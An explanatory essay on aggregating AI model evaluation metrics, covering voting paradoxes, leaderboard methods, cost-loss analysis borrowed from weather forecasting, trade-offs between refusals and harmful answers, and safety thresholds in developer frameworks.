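Higher accuracy, shorter times and shorter answers are better. GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on accuracy and time, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on time and length. Each model beats one of the others on two of the three metrics and loses to the other on two, so counting wins doesn't identify a best model. This is called a Condorcet cycle, after the Marquis de Condorcet, who described the same problem for voters in 1785.

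Average rank doesn't help here, because each model comes first, second and third once, so all three average 2. The Kemeny rule picks the ranking that reverses the fewest of the metrics' pairwise results, but it doesn't produce a winner here either, since three rankings each reverse four of the nine results. *Metritocracy* (2025) describes a proposal to approximate the Kemeny rule with the Borda count.

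Gordienko and colleagues found at least one such cycle in 51 of the 57 subjects. They searched many combinations of three models and three metrics for each subject, and one cycle was enough for a subject to count, so the result doesn't mean that cycles affect most comparisons.

### A weak model that reverses two others

Average rank and mean win rate never produce a cycle, but adding a model can change the order of the models already ranked. Gordienko and colleagues took the 15 most accurate models on High School World History and ranked them by their average position on accuracy, time and length. Claude 3 Opus came third, Qwen1.5 fourth and GPT-3.5 fifth. They then added Llama 2, which was less accurate than all 15. Qwen1.5 rose to third and GPT-3.5 to fourth, while Claude 3 Opus fell to fifth.

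Llama 2 was faster than Claude 3 Opus but slower than GPT-3.5, so adding it moved Claude down one place in the ranking by time and left GPT-3.5 where it was. Adding one model reversed the order of at least one pair among the original 15 in 44 of the 57 subjects.

In the invented comparison, adding two weak models can change the order of the top two. Suppose both new models rank between A and B in mathematics and on harmful requests, and below A and B on the other four metrics. A drops two places on each of those first two metrics, which raises its average rank from 1.33 to 2.00. B's average rank stays at 1.75, so B is now first, although neither model's scores have changed. A developer could exploit this by entering extra models.

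### Arrow's theorem

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that no voting rule based only on rankings can avoid every fault of this kind. The theorem applies when there are at least three candidates (here, models) and two voters (here, metrics). The table lists Arrow's five conditions and, for each, a rule that breaks it.

| Condition | Meaning for AI models | Rule that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
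| Universal domain | The rule works for every possible combination of rankings | Majority voting restricted to metrics that broadly agree |
| Social ordering | The result places every pair of models, allowing ties, and is free of contradictions | Pairwise majority, because of cycles |
| Weak Pareto | A model that is better on every metric ranks higher | Alphabetical order |
| Non-dictatorship | No single metric always decides the order | Ranking by accuracy alone |
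| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | The order of two models depends only on how each metric orders those two | Average rank and mean win rate |

The Formal Logic results help explain why the conditions conflict. Independence means that a rule must settle each pair separately. All three pairs split 2–1, so a rule that treats all metrics and all models alike must settle all three the same way. If it follows the majority, it produces a cycle. If it calls every split vote a tie, other results can produce a contradiction. X may tie with Y, and Y with Z, which implies that X ties with Z, even though X beats Z on every metric. Arrow's proof also covers rules that give some metrics more influence than others.

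Gordienko and colleagues argue that universal domain is the condition to give up. An election has to allow for any set of opinions, but metrics are fairly predictable. For example, larger models tend to be more accurate and slower, so some combinations of rankings rarely occur.

The theorem doesn't apply to an average of raw scores, because the average uses the sizes of the differences between scores. Adding a third model can't change the raw averages of models A and B, but it can change their averages after min–max scaling.

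### Diverse tasks and stable rankings

Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, measured how much adding models can change a ranking. They studied 11 benchmarks that use win rates, including three from HELM and seven from HEIM, a related project for image generators. For each benchmark, they ranked the top fifth of the models, then searched for the group of weaker models that would change that order most if added.

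On more than half of the benchmarks, at least one top model moved at least half as far as it could. For HEIM, that move could be as small as two places, because the top fifth of its 26 models contains only about five. These results also come from a search for the worst case, and most additions would change the ranking less. Still, people who use a leaderboard often care about exactly those top places.

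Zhang and Hardt also scored each benchmark's diversity from 0, when every task ranks the models identically, to 1, when the rankings look random. More diverse benchmarks were less stable, with a correlation of 0.61 between diversity and the share of top pairs that changed order. If every task ranks the models identically, adding a model can't change the order of the others. A benchmark made of one task copied 100 times would therefore be perfectly stable but no more informative than the single task, so stability alone is a poor reason to choose a benchmark.

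They found a stronger correlation, 0.96, for benchmarks that average raw scores. For these benchmarks, the supposedly irrelevant change was to replace part of a task's answer key, sometimes almost all of it, with random labels. This keeps the models in the same order on that task but shrinks the gaps between them, which nearly removes the task from the average. Many evaluators would consider this change relevant, so the result is better evidence that averages depend on the tasks' weights than that averages are unstable.

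### When majority ranking works

A cycle can't occur if the metrics' rankings have enough in common. The best-known case is when the rankings are single-peaked, meaning that the models can be arranged along a line so that each metric ranks one model highest and ranks the others lower as they get further from it in either direction. The economist Duncan Black proved in 1948 that pairwise majority then gives a coherent ranking if the number of voters (here, metrics) is odd.

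Rankings of three models are single-peaked exactly when at least one model never comes last. On Formal Logic, GPT-4 is last on time, Qwen1.5 on length and GPT-3.5 on accuracy, so the rankings are not single-peaked. In a contrasting example from Gordienko and colleagues, on the subject Human Aging, a newer version of GPT-4 is the most accurate, GPT-3.5 is the fastest, and an older GPT-4 gives the shortest answers. The older GPT-4 is second on the other two metrics, so it never comes last, and it beats each rival on two of the three metrics.

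The paper also considers two other patterns:

- Group-separable rankings let us split any set of models into two groups so that every metric places one group entirely above the other, although the metrics may differ on which group is on top.
- Distance-restricted rankings are almost identical, and any two metrics disagree about at most one pair of models.

Gordienko and colleagues checked 83 sets of models, each with 42 combinations of three to six metrics. The rankings were single-peaked in all 57 subjects for 40.9% of the 3,486 pairings of model set and metric combination, group-separable for 34.7% and distance-restricted for 13.2%. At least one of these conditions held in all 57 subjects for 46.5% of the pairings. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary for pairwise majority to give a coherent ranking, and it gave one in 93.7% of the individual cases, compared with 66.6% for random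 rankings.

The choice of metrics made a large difference. The table gives the share of individual cases with three metrics, where efficiency means time or answer length.

| Metrics | Single-peaked | Group-separable | Coherent majority ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three for accuracy | 99.98% | 99.8% | 100% |
| Two for accuracy, one for efficiency | 82.4% | 88.3% | 99.9% |
| One for accuracy, two for efficiency | 39.8% | 53.6% | 80.8% |

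The high figures are less impressive than they look because the accuracy metrics are four versions of the same check, differing in how strictly an answer has to match the key. When a majority is taken over two of them and one efficiency metric, the two accuracy metrics usually agree and decide the outcome, so the result is close to a ranking by accuracy alone. Most people want help with results like those in the last row, where the metrics conflict and about one case in five has no coherent majority ranking.

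Majority rankings were also coherent less often in larger comparisons. With three metrics, the ranking was coherent in 98.3% of cases for three models and 80.0% for nine. With four metrics and nine models, it was coherent in 58.5% of cases.

Even a coherent ranking may change with the choice of test questions. Gordienko and colleagues took the cases with a coherent ranking on accuracy, time and length and resampled the test questions. The same model beat all the others in 87.1% of the samples on average, and the entire ranking stayed the same in 75.6%. Evaluators therefore have to check whether a majority ranking could be due to chance, as they would with any single score.

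### HELM's change to average scores

HELM's more recent leaderboards, including Stanford CRFM's *HELM Arabic* (2025), report a mean score instead of leading with mean win rate. A model's mean score stays the same when another model is added, and it reflects the size of each win, two advantages that probably mattered for a leaderboard that keeps adding models.

The HELM Long Context leaderboard, which Stanford CRFM published in September 2025, shows the effect of the change. It has results for 11 models on five tasks with very long inputs. GPT-4.1 comes first by either measure, but GPT-4.1 mini is second by mean score and fifth by mean win rate, and Llama 4 Maverick is the reverse.

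| Task | GPT-4.1 mini | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|
| Questions that need one passage | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| Questions that need several passages | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| Multiple-choice questions about a novel | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| Summary of a novel | 0.160 | 0.161 |
| Finding repeated requests in a long conversation | 0.208 | 0.215 |
| Mean score | 0.530 | 0.519 |
| Mean win rate | 65% | 72% |

Maverick wins three tasks to mini's two, but two of its wins are by less than 0.01. Counting wins gives each of these the same weight as mini's lead of 0.09 on questions that need several passages. With only 100 test items per task, the two narrow wins could easily be due to chance.

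Mean win rate replaces the distance between two scores with the number of other models between them. Maverick's lead of 0.07 on multiple-choice questions counts as 5.5 places because many models scored between 0.82 and 0.89. Mini's larger lead of 0.09 on questions that need several passages counts as only 3.5 places. So an evaluator who uses ranks to avoid choosing a scale still has one, and it depends on which models are in the table.

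Ranking models by mean score is not clearly fairer than counting wins. Scores on multiple-choice questions range from 0.72 to 0.97, while scores on summaries range only from 0.11 to 0.176, so summaries have little influence on the mean. The two measures use different scales, and neither is based on what users need.

The same objection applies to A's 4–2 win over B. A's lead of one percentage point on long-document questions counts as one win, and so does B's rate of harmful answers, which is half of A's. If only statistically significant differences counted, A would win 1–0 before correcting for multiple comparisons and tie 0–0 afterwards. For two close models, the size and uncertainty of each difference are more useful than the number of wins.

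Stanford CRFM moved HELM into maintenance mode on 1 June 2026, according to CRFM's *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)*.

### Ratings from votes

Arena, also known as LMArena, collects votes from people instead of treating metrics as voters. Its ratings do use the size of a win, in the sense of how large a share of the votes each model gets. It fits a Bradley–Terry model, named after the statisticians who published it in 1952, which gives each AI model a single number θ for its quality:

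probability that X beats Y = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ_X − θ_Y))

If X wins 60% of its votes against Y, the gap between their ratings is ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41. If Y also wins 60% against Z, the gap between X and Z is 0.81, and the formula predicts that X will win 69% of votes against Z. Arena can therefore place two models on the same scale even if they have rarely been compared directly. It calculates the ratings that make all the observed votes most likely, and shows a tie when the confidence intervals of two models overlap.

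Voters can also declare a tie or mark both answers as bad. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026), which analyses Arena data, counts a tie as half a win for each model and excludes votes for "both bad". Two models could therefore look equal even if both are poor.

The formula assumes that one number describes each model's quality for everyone, so it can't represent a cycle. If every pair received the same number of votes, and X beat Y, Y beat Z and Z beat X with 60% each, all three models would get the same rating, and the formula would predict a 50–50 split for every pair.

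It also can't distinguish between a population with two opposed groups and one with more varied tastes. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with six models, a to f. In one population, 60% of users rank them from a to f and the other 40% rank them from f to a. In another, tastes vary much more, but everyone's favourite is a, b or c. The votes for each pair of models split the same way in both populations, so Bradley–Terry ranks the models from a to f in both cases. If users try only the top three, everyone in the second population finds their favourite, but 40% of the first population sees only the three models they like least.

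Haghtalab and colleagues propose a rule to prevent this. For a list of the top k models, no more than 1/k of users should prefer the same excluded model to everything on the list. In the divided population, 40% of users prefer f to a, b and c, which is more than a third, so f should be in the top three. Their method guarantees only a looser version of the rule, but in tests based on Arena data it came closer to meeting the rule than Bradley–Terry did. It needs several comparisons from each person, and it selects models to serve a range of users instead of selecting those with the highest average appeal.

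### Leaving some models unranked

An evaluator can also decline to produce a full ranking. *Challenging the Abilities of Large Language Models in Italian* (Nissim, Croce and colleagues, 2025) tested four models on 22 challenges with 95 sub-tasks, and deliberately didn't name a winner or average the results into one score. That keeps all the detail, but someone who needs to choose a model has to do most of the comparison themselves.

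A compromise is to report which models dominate which, and to shortlist those that no other model dominates. In the HELM Long Context results, one model dominates the other in 25 of the 55 pairs. Five models make the shortlist: GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Palmyra X5, Llama 4 Maverick and Llama 4 Scout. GPT-4.1 mini has the second-highest mean score but is excluded because GPT-4.1 beats it on every task. Scout ranks eighth by mean score and makes the shortlist because it scores 0.002 higher than GPT-4.1 on summaries.

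Such a tiny lead shouldn't keep a model on the shortlist. If we treat differences of 0.002 or less as ties, GPT-4.1 also dominates Gemini 2.0 Flash and both versions of Llama 4, which leaves only GPT-4.1 and Palmyra X5 on the shortlist. The cut-off is arbitrary, and a statistical test would be better.

In 2024, Jansen and colleagues developed a statistical approach for comparing methods over many datasets, using what they call generalised stochastic dominance. One method dominates another if its expected result is at least as good on every scale that respects the order of the results and, for metrics with meaningful units, the distances between them. Because it uses those distances, this approach can rank more pairs of methods than ordinary dominance. Their test also allows for the chance that another selection of datasets would have given a different answer.

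Majority voting can produce a shortlist as well. When there is a cycle, Gordienko and colleagues recommend reporting the Smith set, the smallest group in which every model beats every model outside it. They tested this on 80 datasets from OpenML, a public collection, comparing seven older machine-learning methods on accuracy, training time and prediction time. Majority voting gave a coherent ranking on 40 datasets and a single winner on 21 more. On 18 of the remaining 19, the Smith set left out at least one method.

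Counting wins is more decisive than dominance, but only because it gives each metric an equal vote. If two metrics measure speed and one measures accuracy, a fast method can win despite being far less accurate. A dominance shortlist doesn't assume that the metrics matter equally, and it leaves the choice between its members to the user. In the HELM results, Palmyra X5 beats GPT-4.1 at finding details in long conversations by 0.256 to 0.214, so someone whose product has to do this has a reason to try it. GPT-4.1 is the better choice for the other four tasks.

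## When should a bad safety result not be offset by good results elsewhere?

Averages and win counts both allow a good result on one metric to make up for a bad result on another, which is called compensation. In the plain average of the six invented metrics, solving one more coding task in every hundred makes up for answering one more harmful request in every hundred. Model A led on that average and would have kept its lead until it answered 6.6% of harmful requests, 11 times Model B's rate.

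The alternative is a limit, a level that a model has to meet whatever its other scores. If a chatbot's operator rejected any model that answered more than 1% of harmful requests, A would fail despite its lead in coding, and B would pass. With a limit of 1.5%, both would pass, and the operator would have to choose between them on other grounds. Whether to let a good score offset a bad one depends on how much harm each kind of error does, and meteorologists have a simple model for working that out.

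### The cost-loss model

Suppose a storm costs someone a loss L unless they protect themselves beforehand at a cost C. Richardson, in *Predictability and economic value*, compares what this person would pay per day under different strategies. Let o be the share of days with a storm:

- always protecting costs C;
- never protecting costs oL;
- protecting only when a perfect forecast predicts a storm costs oC.

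A real forecast produces hits, false alarms and misses. If these make up shares a, b and c of all days, following the forecast costs (a + b)C + cL. Without a forecast, the person would choose the cheaper of the first two strategies. The value of the forecast is the share of the possible saving that it achieves:

V = (cost without a forecast − cost with the forecast) / (cost without a forecast − cost with a perfect forecast)

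This is a skill score measured in money instead of errors, so a forecast with a negative value is worse than none.

An invented example shows why two people can disagree about which forecast is better. Over 100 days with ten storms, a cautious forecast gives 27 warnings and misses one storm, while a sparing forecast gives 11 warnings and misses four. Each storm costs 100 if no protection is in place.

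| Cost of protection | Total cost, cautious forecast | Total cost, sparing forecast | Total cost, no forecast | Value, cautious | Value, sparing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 154 | 422 | 200 | 0.26 | −1.23 |
| 10 | 370 | 510 | 1,000 | 0.70 | 0.54 |
| 30 | 910 | 730 | 1,000 | 0.13 | 0.39 |
| 60 | 1,720 | 1,060 | 1,000 | −1.80 | −0.15 |

A user who follows the cautious forecast pays for protection on 16 more days and avoids three losses. The cautious forecast is therefore the better choice when 16C is less than 3L, which means the ratio of the daily cost of protection to the loss, C/L, is below about 0.19.

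The same thing happens with real forecasts. In *Assessing The Real-World Economic Value of Weather Forecasts under Compounding Extremes*, Olivetti, Messori and colleagues (2026) compared ECMWF's physics-based high-resolution forecast with its learned model, AIFS. In some southern European cities, the physics-based forecast predicted more of the extremes and was better for people with cheap protection, while AIFS gave fewer false alarms and was better for people with expensive protection.

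Some users get nothing from a forecast that helps others. Richardson examined a single ECMWF forecast of more than 1 mm of rain, five days ahead. Users with a cost-loss ratio of about 0.3 got up to 40% of the value of a perfect forecast, but those with ratios below 0.2 or above 0.6 got none. The few studies of actual users have found low ratios, such as 0.03 for drying raisins and 0.125 for gritting winter roads.

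Probabilities help because each user can choose how likely a storm must be before they act. If protection costs C and prevents a loss of L, and the chance of a storm is p, the average loss from doing nothing is pL, so protection is worthwhile when p is greater than C/L. A 15% chance therefore justifies protection for someone with a C/L ratio of 0.1 but not for someone with a ratio of 0.5. In *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting* (2026), a single forecast one day ahead had value for ratios between about 0.06 and 0.56, while an ensemble had value between 0.01 and 0.89.

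An average over users can hide most of the variation in a forecast's value between them. For forecasts of more than 20 mm of rain, which fell in about 2% of cases, Richardson found that the ensemble's average value across all possible cost-loss ratios was only 0.06, but the users it suited best got about 60% of the value of a perfect forecast.

### The price of a harmful answer

A chatbot's refusal works like protection. It prevents harm if the request is harmful, but denies someone a useful answer if the request is harmless. Refusing a harmful request has no downside worth counting. This differs slightly from the storm example, but Richardson's general version allows a different cost for each outcome.

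Suppose 1,000 out of a million requests are harmful, and A answers 12 of them while B answers six. Of the 999,000 harmless requests, A refuses 39,960 and B refuses 49,950. Choosing B therefore avoids six harmful answers but adds 9,990 wrongful refusals. B is preferable only if one harmful answer is worse than 9,990/6 = 1,665 wrongful refusals.

| Share of requests that are harmful | Harmful answers avoided by B, per million requests | Extra refusals by B, per million requests | Refusals per harmful answer avoided |
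|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 60 | 9,900 | 165 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 6 | 9,990 | 1,665 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.6 | 9,999 | 16,665 |

If each wrongful refusal wastes a minute while the user rephrases the question, 1,665 of them waste about 28 hours. Most people would accept that to prevent one serious crime, but few would to prevent one rude joke. The share of requests that are harmful matters just as much, and a benchmark with equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts doesn't measure it. Neither difference between A and B is statistically significant, so the true figure could be far from 1,665.

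The calculation treats all harmful answers as equally bad. On the invented test, B answered four harmful requests that A refused. If one of those four was for help with a weapon and A's failures were all minor, A would be the safer model despite its higher failure rate.

It also assumes that people ask only once, but an attacker can rephrase a refused request and try again. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, an attacker making 100 attempts would succeed at least once 70% of the time against A and 45% of the time against B. With 500 attempts, the figures would be 99.8% and 95%, so B would have little advantage left. Real attempts aren't independent, since a model may refuse some requests however they are worded, but an average over single attempts still understates the danger from someone who keeps trying.

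It is also hard to put a monetary value on some harms. Palmer and Richardson accept that the loss in a disaster includes human suffering, but their model requires a number for it. Richardson proposes asking people about their preferences instead of money. They choose between a certain outcome and a gamble between the best and worst outcomes, and the odds at which they become indifferent give the number. This also allows for people who would pay more than the average loss to avoid a catastrophe. The method works less well when the person choosing is not the one who would be harmed. For example, a company that deploys a chatbot gets most of the benefit from fewer refusals, while the victim of a harmful answer may never have used the product.

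The total harm isn't always the sum of the individual losses. Olivetti and colleagues added penalties for compounding losses and for users losing trust after repeated false alarms, and these assumptions often changed which forecast was more valuable. Repeated refusals could similarly drive people to a less careful chatbot, which would reduce the benefit of choosing B.

### Rare failures behind a good average

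Rare events have little effect on an average, even when the errors are large. Suppose a weather model has a root-mean-square error (RMSE) of 2.0 degrees on ordinary days and 3 degrees on record-breaking days, which are one day in a thousand. A new model has an RMSE of 1.9 degrees on ordinary days and 6 degrees on record-breaking days. The new model's overall RMSE is lower, at 1.91 degrees compared with 2.00, so it looks better even though its error is twice as large on the days when people most need a warning.

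One response is to score extremes separately. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *An extension of WeatherBench 2 to binary hydroclimatic forecasts*, made scorecards with 17 measures of how well models predicted wet and warm extremes in 2020. They counted a day as extreme if its rainfall or highest temperature was in the top tenth for that place. Their main measure, the ROC skill score, shows how well a forecast separates days with an extreme from days without one. A perfect forecast scores 1, and guessing scores 0. These are some of the global results:

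| Forecast | Wet, 3 days | Wet, 10 days | Warm, 3 days | Warm, 10 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECMWF high-resolution forecast | 0.59 | 0.16 | 0.68 | 0.42 |
| ECMWF ensemble | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.92 | 0.86 |
| GraphCast | 0.61 | 0.16 | 0.68 | 0.39 |
| FuXi (another learned model) | 0.54 | 0.08 | 0.68 | 0.32 |

For warm extremes, the learned models matched or slightly beat ECMWF's single forecast in the first three days and then fell behind, as their forecasts became smoother. The ensemble leads partly because, under this measure, it gets credit for every probability at which a user might act, while a single forecast gets credit for only one set of yes-or-no warnings.

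The choice among the 17 measures also matters. When Zhao and colleagues raised the definition of an extreme from the top fifth of days to the top hundredth, GraphCast's ROC skill score for rain five days ahead fell from 0.43 to 0.23, which makes sense because rarer events are harder to predict. But a measure based on squared forecast error improved from 0.81 to 0.98. That second measure has the same fault as Finley's percentage correct, which rewarded never predicting a tornado.

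Even a separate score for extremes can hide a local failure. FuXi's global score for wet extremes at three days was 0.54, but at one point in northern Africa it was −1.00, the worst possible. That point is in a desert, where a trace of rain may count as extreme, so the failure probably matters little. A similar score in a flood-prone city would matter a great deal but would barely change the global score.

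### Can learned models predict record-breaking weather?

A model's training data include many days in the top tenth for a given location, but none there as extreme as a new record. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, identified 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records over land in 2020, counting each grid point and time separately. Most of the learned models they tested had smaller errors than ECMWF's high-resolution forecast over all cases, but ECMWF's forecast was better on the records at nearly all lead times. The learned models underestimated the records, and the underestimates were larger when the old record was broken by a wider margin.

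Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* that this comparison was unfair. A learned model trained to minimise squared error predicts the average of the possible outcomes. If 36 and 42 degrees are equally likely tomorrow, its best forecast is 39, even if it has correctly learned that 42 is possible. ECMWF's single forecast is one physically possible outcome, so it will sometimes reach 42.

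Wessel et al. therefore compared ensembles' forecasts of heat in 2022. The first column of results shows the improvement over ECMWF's ensemble in predicting, three days ahead, whether a record would be broken. The second shows how often an actual record exceeded every forecast in the ensemble, across lead times of up to five days.

| Ensemble | Improvement | Records above every forecast |
|---|---|---|
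| ECMWF, uncorrected | – | 39–45% |
| ECMWF, with statistical correction | 14% | 9–16% |
| WeatherGen (learned) | 21% | 11–21% |
| WeatherNext 2 (learned) | 24% | 9–17% |

These results used ECMWF's own analysis as the truth. Against weather station observations, the learned ensembles were still better, but by only 7% and 10% at three days ahead. Against ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of past weather, the ranking depended on the measure and the time of day.

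Both studies can be right. A single learned forecast is likely to understate a record, while a learned ensemble may give better warnings of extreme heat than ECMWF's ensemble gave in 2022. In *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather*, Messori, Lau and colleagues (2026) reviewed 73 published studies and concluded that physics-based models still have the advantage in forecasting records. But they excluded preprints from the formal review, and only a handful of the 73 studies examined records. Nearly all the evaluations of records used single forecasts.

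The review also shows that a record-breaking event can be less novel than it appears. GraphCast and AIFS predicted the 2024 rainfall in Dubai up to eight days ahead, although it was roughly twice the highest amount for that region in their training data, probably because they had learned from similar storms elsewhere. When researchers trained FourCastNet without strong tropical cyclones, it predicted the most intense ones poorly. A good score on moderate cases is therefore weak evidence about severe cases unless the training data contain something similar.

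### The forecaster's dilemma

After a disaster, people ask who predicted it. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2017), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, warn that judging forecasts only on extreme outcomes can discredit skilful forecasters. If we scored Finley on just the 51 occasions with a tornado, he would get 28 right, or 55%. Someone who predicted a tornado every time would get all 51 right, and their 2,752 false alarms would not count. Forecasters scored this way have to choose between honest forecasts and good scores. Similarly, a safety test made up only of harmful requests rewards a model that always refuses.

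Zhang and colleagues recognised the problem and ran a second test on cases where the forecast, instead of the observation, broke the record. ECMWF's forecast was still better. But a model can avoid being tested on a case by predicting a value just below the record. Loveday and Hertneky (2025), in *Evaluating Extreme Precipitation Forecasts*, criticise an earlier version of the study for selecting cases where either the forecast or the observation was extreme. They cite a proof that this doesn't remove the dilemma.

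Their remedy is to keep every case and give more weight to the values that matter. The threshold-weighted CRPS does this:

score = ∫ [F(z) − 1(y ≤ z)]² w(z) dz

Here y is the observed value, and F(z) is the forecast probability that the value will be at most z. The term 1(y ≤ z) is 1 if y ≤ z and 0 otherwise. The weight w(z) sets how much each level counts. If the weight is 1 above a threshold t and 0 below it, the score for a single forecast x is |max(x, t) − max(y, t)|. These invented examples use a threshold of 40 degrees, and lower scores are better.

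| Forecast | Observed | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 43 | 45 | 2 |
| 35 | 45 | 5 |
| 44 | 36 | 4 |
| 30 | 36 | 0 |

The score ignores errors on ordinary days but penalises both missed extremes and false alarms. Someone who forecast 45 degrees every day would lose 5 points on every day that stayed below 40. The score is also proper, which means forecasters get the best expected result by reporting the probabilities they believe.

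This weighting can change the ranking. Loveday and Hertneky compared GraphCast with HRRR, a detailed physics-based model, on 32 months of US rainfall. Over areas of equal size, HRRR had the better ordinary CRPS at every lead time up to two days. When only rainfall above the local 99th percentile counted, HRRR was better only at short lead times. In earlier work they describe, meteorologists and automated temperature forecasts did not differ significantly on an ordinary squared-error score, but the meteorologists were better at extremes on a threshold-weighted one.

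An AI evaluator could similarly keep harmless requests in the test and give the most dangerous requests more weight, with the weights fixed in advance. The result would still be an average, so if helping with a weapon counted a hundred times as much as an insult, a model could make up for helping once by avoiding a hundred insults. To rule that out, the evaluator would have to limit how often a model may help with weapons, whatever its average.

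### Capability results that trigger safeguards

Several companies that build the most capable AI models have published safety frameworks with limits of this kind. The limits usually apply to what a model can do as well as how it behaves. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracked three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model that reached the High level needed sufficient safeguards before release, and one that reached the next level, Critical, also needed them during development.

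A high score on these tests is a warning. A model that becomes much better at planning laboratory work may help a vaccine researcher, but it may also help someone who wants to spread a disease. It would be misleading to colour the cell blue on a scorecard or add the score to a capability index without comment. ECMWF uses purple and green cells for quantities where more is not necessarily better, and those colours are a closer match for these scores.

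A developer also needs the capability result to judge the other safety scores, such as the refusal rate. Answering 0.6% of harmful requests may be acceptable for a model that can offer no more help than a textbook, but the same rate could be unacceptable for one that can guide a beginner through making a weapon, because each failure would do more damage.

No single test can settle whether a model has crossed such a line. Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI began with automated tests that had preset warning levels, then checked the results with more detailed studies, such as trials with people or probing by experts. An internal safety group weighed the evidence and advised the company's leaders. Unlike in an average, a weak result in cybersecurity can't cancel a worrying one in biology. Within one area, a weak result can be reassuring if the model fails at a step an attacker can't skip, although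 a person with some training might be able to do that step themselves.

Uncertainty about a model's safety can be a reason for caution. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards than its earlier models. It had not established that the model had reached the relevant capability threshold, but it could no longer clearly rule that out. Under this approach, a developer needs evidence before leaving out a safeguard, and not just before claiming an improvement, as in an ordinary comparison.

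### The case against hard limits

When a model's true rate is near a limit, its measured score can fall on either side by chance. Suppose the limit is 1% and the test has 1,000 harmful requests. A model with a true rate of 1.2% would pass about 35% of the time, while one with a true rate of 0.8% would fail about 18% of the time. If the first model's developer could run the test three times with new requests and report the best result, the model would pass 72% of the time.

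A stricter rule would require the 95% upper confidence bound to be below 1%. A model could then answer no more than four of the 1,000 requests, so even Model B, with six, would fail. B would pass if it kept the same rate on a test with 3,000 requests. The rule gives developers a reason to run larger tests, but it can delay the release of a safe model until they do.

The position of the line is often arbitrary too. With a 1% limit, 0.99% passes and 1.01% fails, though there is hardly any difference in safety between them. Measurement makes this worse because the cases that cross a line can depend on the data source. Wessel and colleagues found 622,799 cases of record heat for 2022 in ERA5 and 795,818 in ECMWF's operational analysis, but only 317,268 cases were in both, although both are good descriptions of the same year's weather. Two reasonable judges of chatbot answers could disagree just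 as much about which ones cross a line.

A limit also gives a developer no reward for doing better than it requires. A company facing a 1% limit might stop work at 0.99%. It might also test a dangerous capability less thoroughly if a high score would require expensive safeguards. A developer may also be able to change a limit it sets for itself. OpenAI's 2025 framework allowed the company to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

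Another objection comes from the cost-loss model. A limit treats any harm above it as infinitely bad, so a model that refused half of all harmless requests could pass while a far more useful one narrowly failed. This would be a bad way to handle insults or mild misinformation, where people can recover from a mistake and weigh its harm against the harm of refusals. A limit is easier to defend for harms that are severe, irreversible and likely to fall on people who had no say, because no number of solved coding tasks can make up for them.

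The operator of the invented chatbot could use both methods: set a strict limit for a small group of the most dangerous requests, test those repeatedly, and weigh answers to the other harmful requests against wrongful refusals. To apply this to A and B, someone would first have to read the 16 harmful requests that at least one of them answered.

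## What goes wrong when models are built to do well on the reported scores?

A developer can raise a model's score without making the model more useful. Meteorologists know, for example, that blurring a forecast can reduce its squared error.

### Why squared error rewards a blurred forecast

Suppose a storm will drop 10 mm of rain on one of five towns, each equally likely, and leave the other four dry. The table shows the scores of three invented forecasts on a day when the storm hits the second town.

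| Forecast | Rain in the five towns (mm) | RMSE | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp, but one town out | 0, 0, 10, 0, 0 | 6.3 | 4.0 |
| No storm | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 4.5 | 2.0 |
| Blurred | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 4.0 | 3.2 |

The sharp forecast gets the storm's strength right but puts the storm in the wrong town. It loses points both for the rain it predicted in the third town and for the rain it missed in the second, which meteorologists call the double penalty. The blurred forecast has the lowest RMSE, although it predicts drizzle everywhere and would warn nobody of a flood.

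If the forecaster picks a town at random for the sharp forecast, the storm is in the right place one day in five, and the average squared error is 0.8 × 40 = 32, twice the blurred forecast's 16. Forecasting the mean of the possible outcomes, which is 2 mm in each town, gives the lowest squared error on average. Forecasting the median gives the lowest mean absolute error. Each town will probably stay dry, so the median is zero everywhere, and the best forecast by that score predicts no rain in any town.

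### Hedging and proper scores

Forecasters hedge when they try to improve their score by issuing a forecast that differs from their real judgement. *What is a realistic forecast?* (Ben Bouallègue, 2026) revisits Murphy's principle that a forecast should always match the forecaster's best judgement. A proper scoring rule, such as the threshold-weighted CRPS, removes the reason to hedge, because forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probabilities they believe.

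Suppose a forecaster believes that the chance of rain is 70% and reports a probability p. The Brier score is the squared difference between p and the outcome, which counts as 1 if it rains and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and the expected score is

0.7(1 − p)² + 0.3p² = 0.21 + (p − 0.7)²

The expected squared difference is lowest when p is 0.7, so the forecaster does best by reporting the probability they believe. If the score were the absolute difference instead, the expected score would be 0.7(1 − p) + 0.3p = 0.7 − 0.4p. That is lowest when p is 1, so the forecaster would do best by claiming to be certain.

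Whether a blurred forecast counts as hedging depends on the question. A forecast of 2 mm for every town is the honest answer for someone who asks how much rain to expect on average, but it misleads someone who wants a picture of what tomorrow could look like, because rain never falls that way from this storm. In *Probabilistic measures afford fair comparisons of AIWP and NWP model output*, Gneiting, Biegert and colleagues (2025) note that forecasters of single values need to know in advance which score or quantity they are aiming for. A physics-based model has no such target and instead simulates one way the weather could develop.

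### Weather models trained on the score

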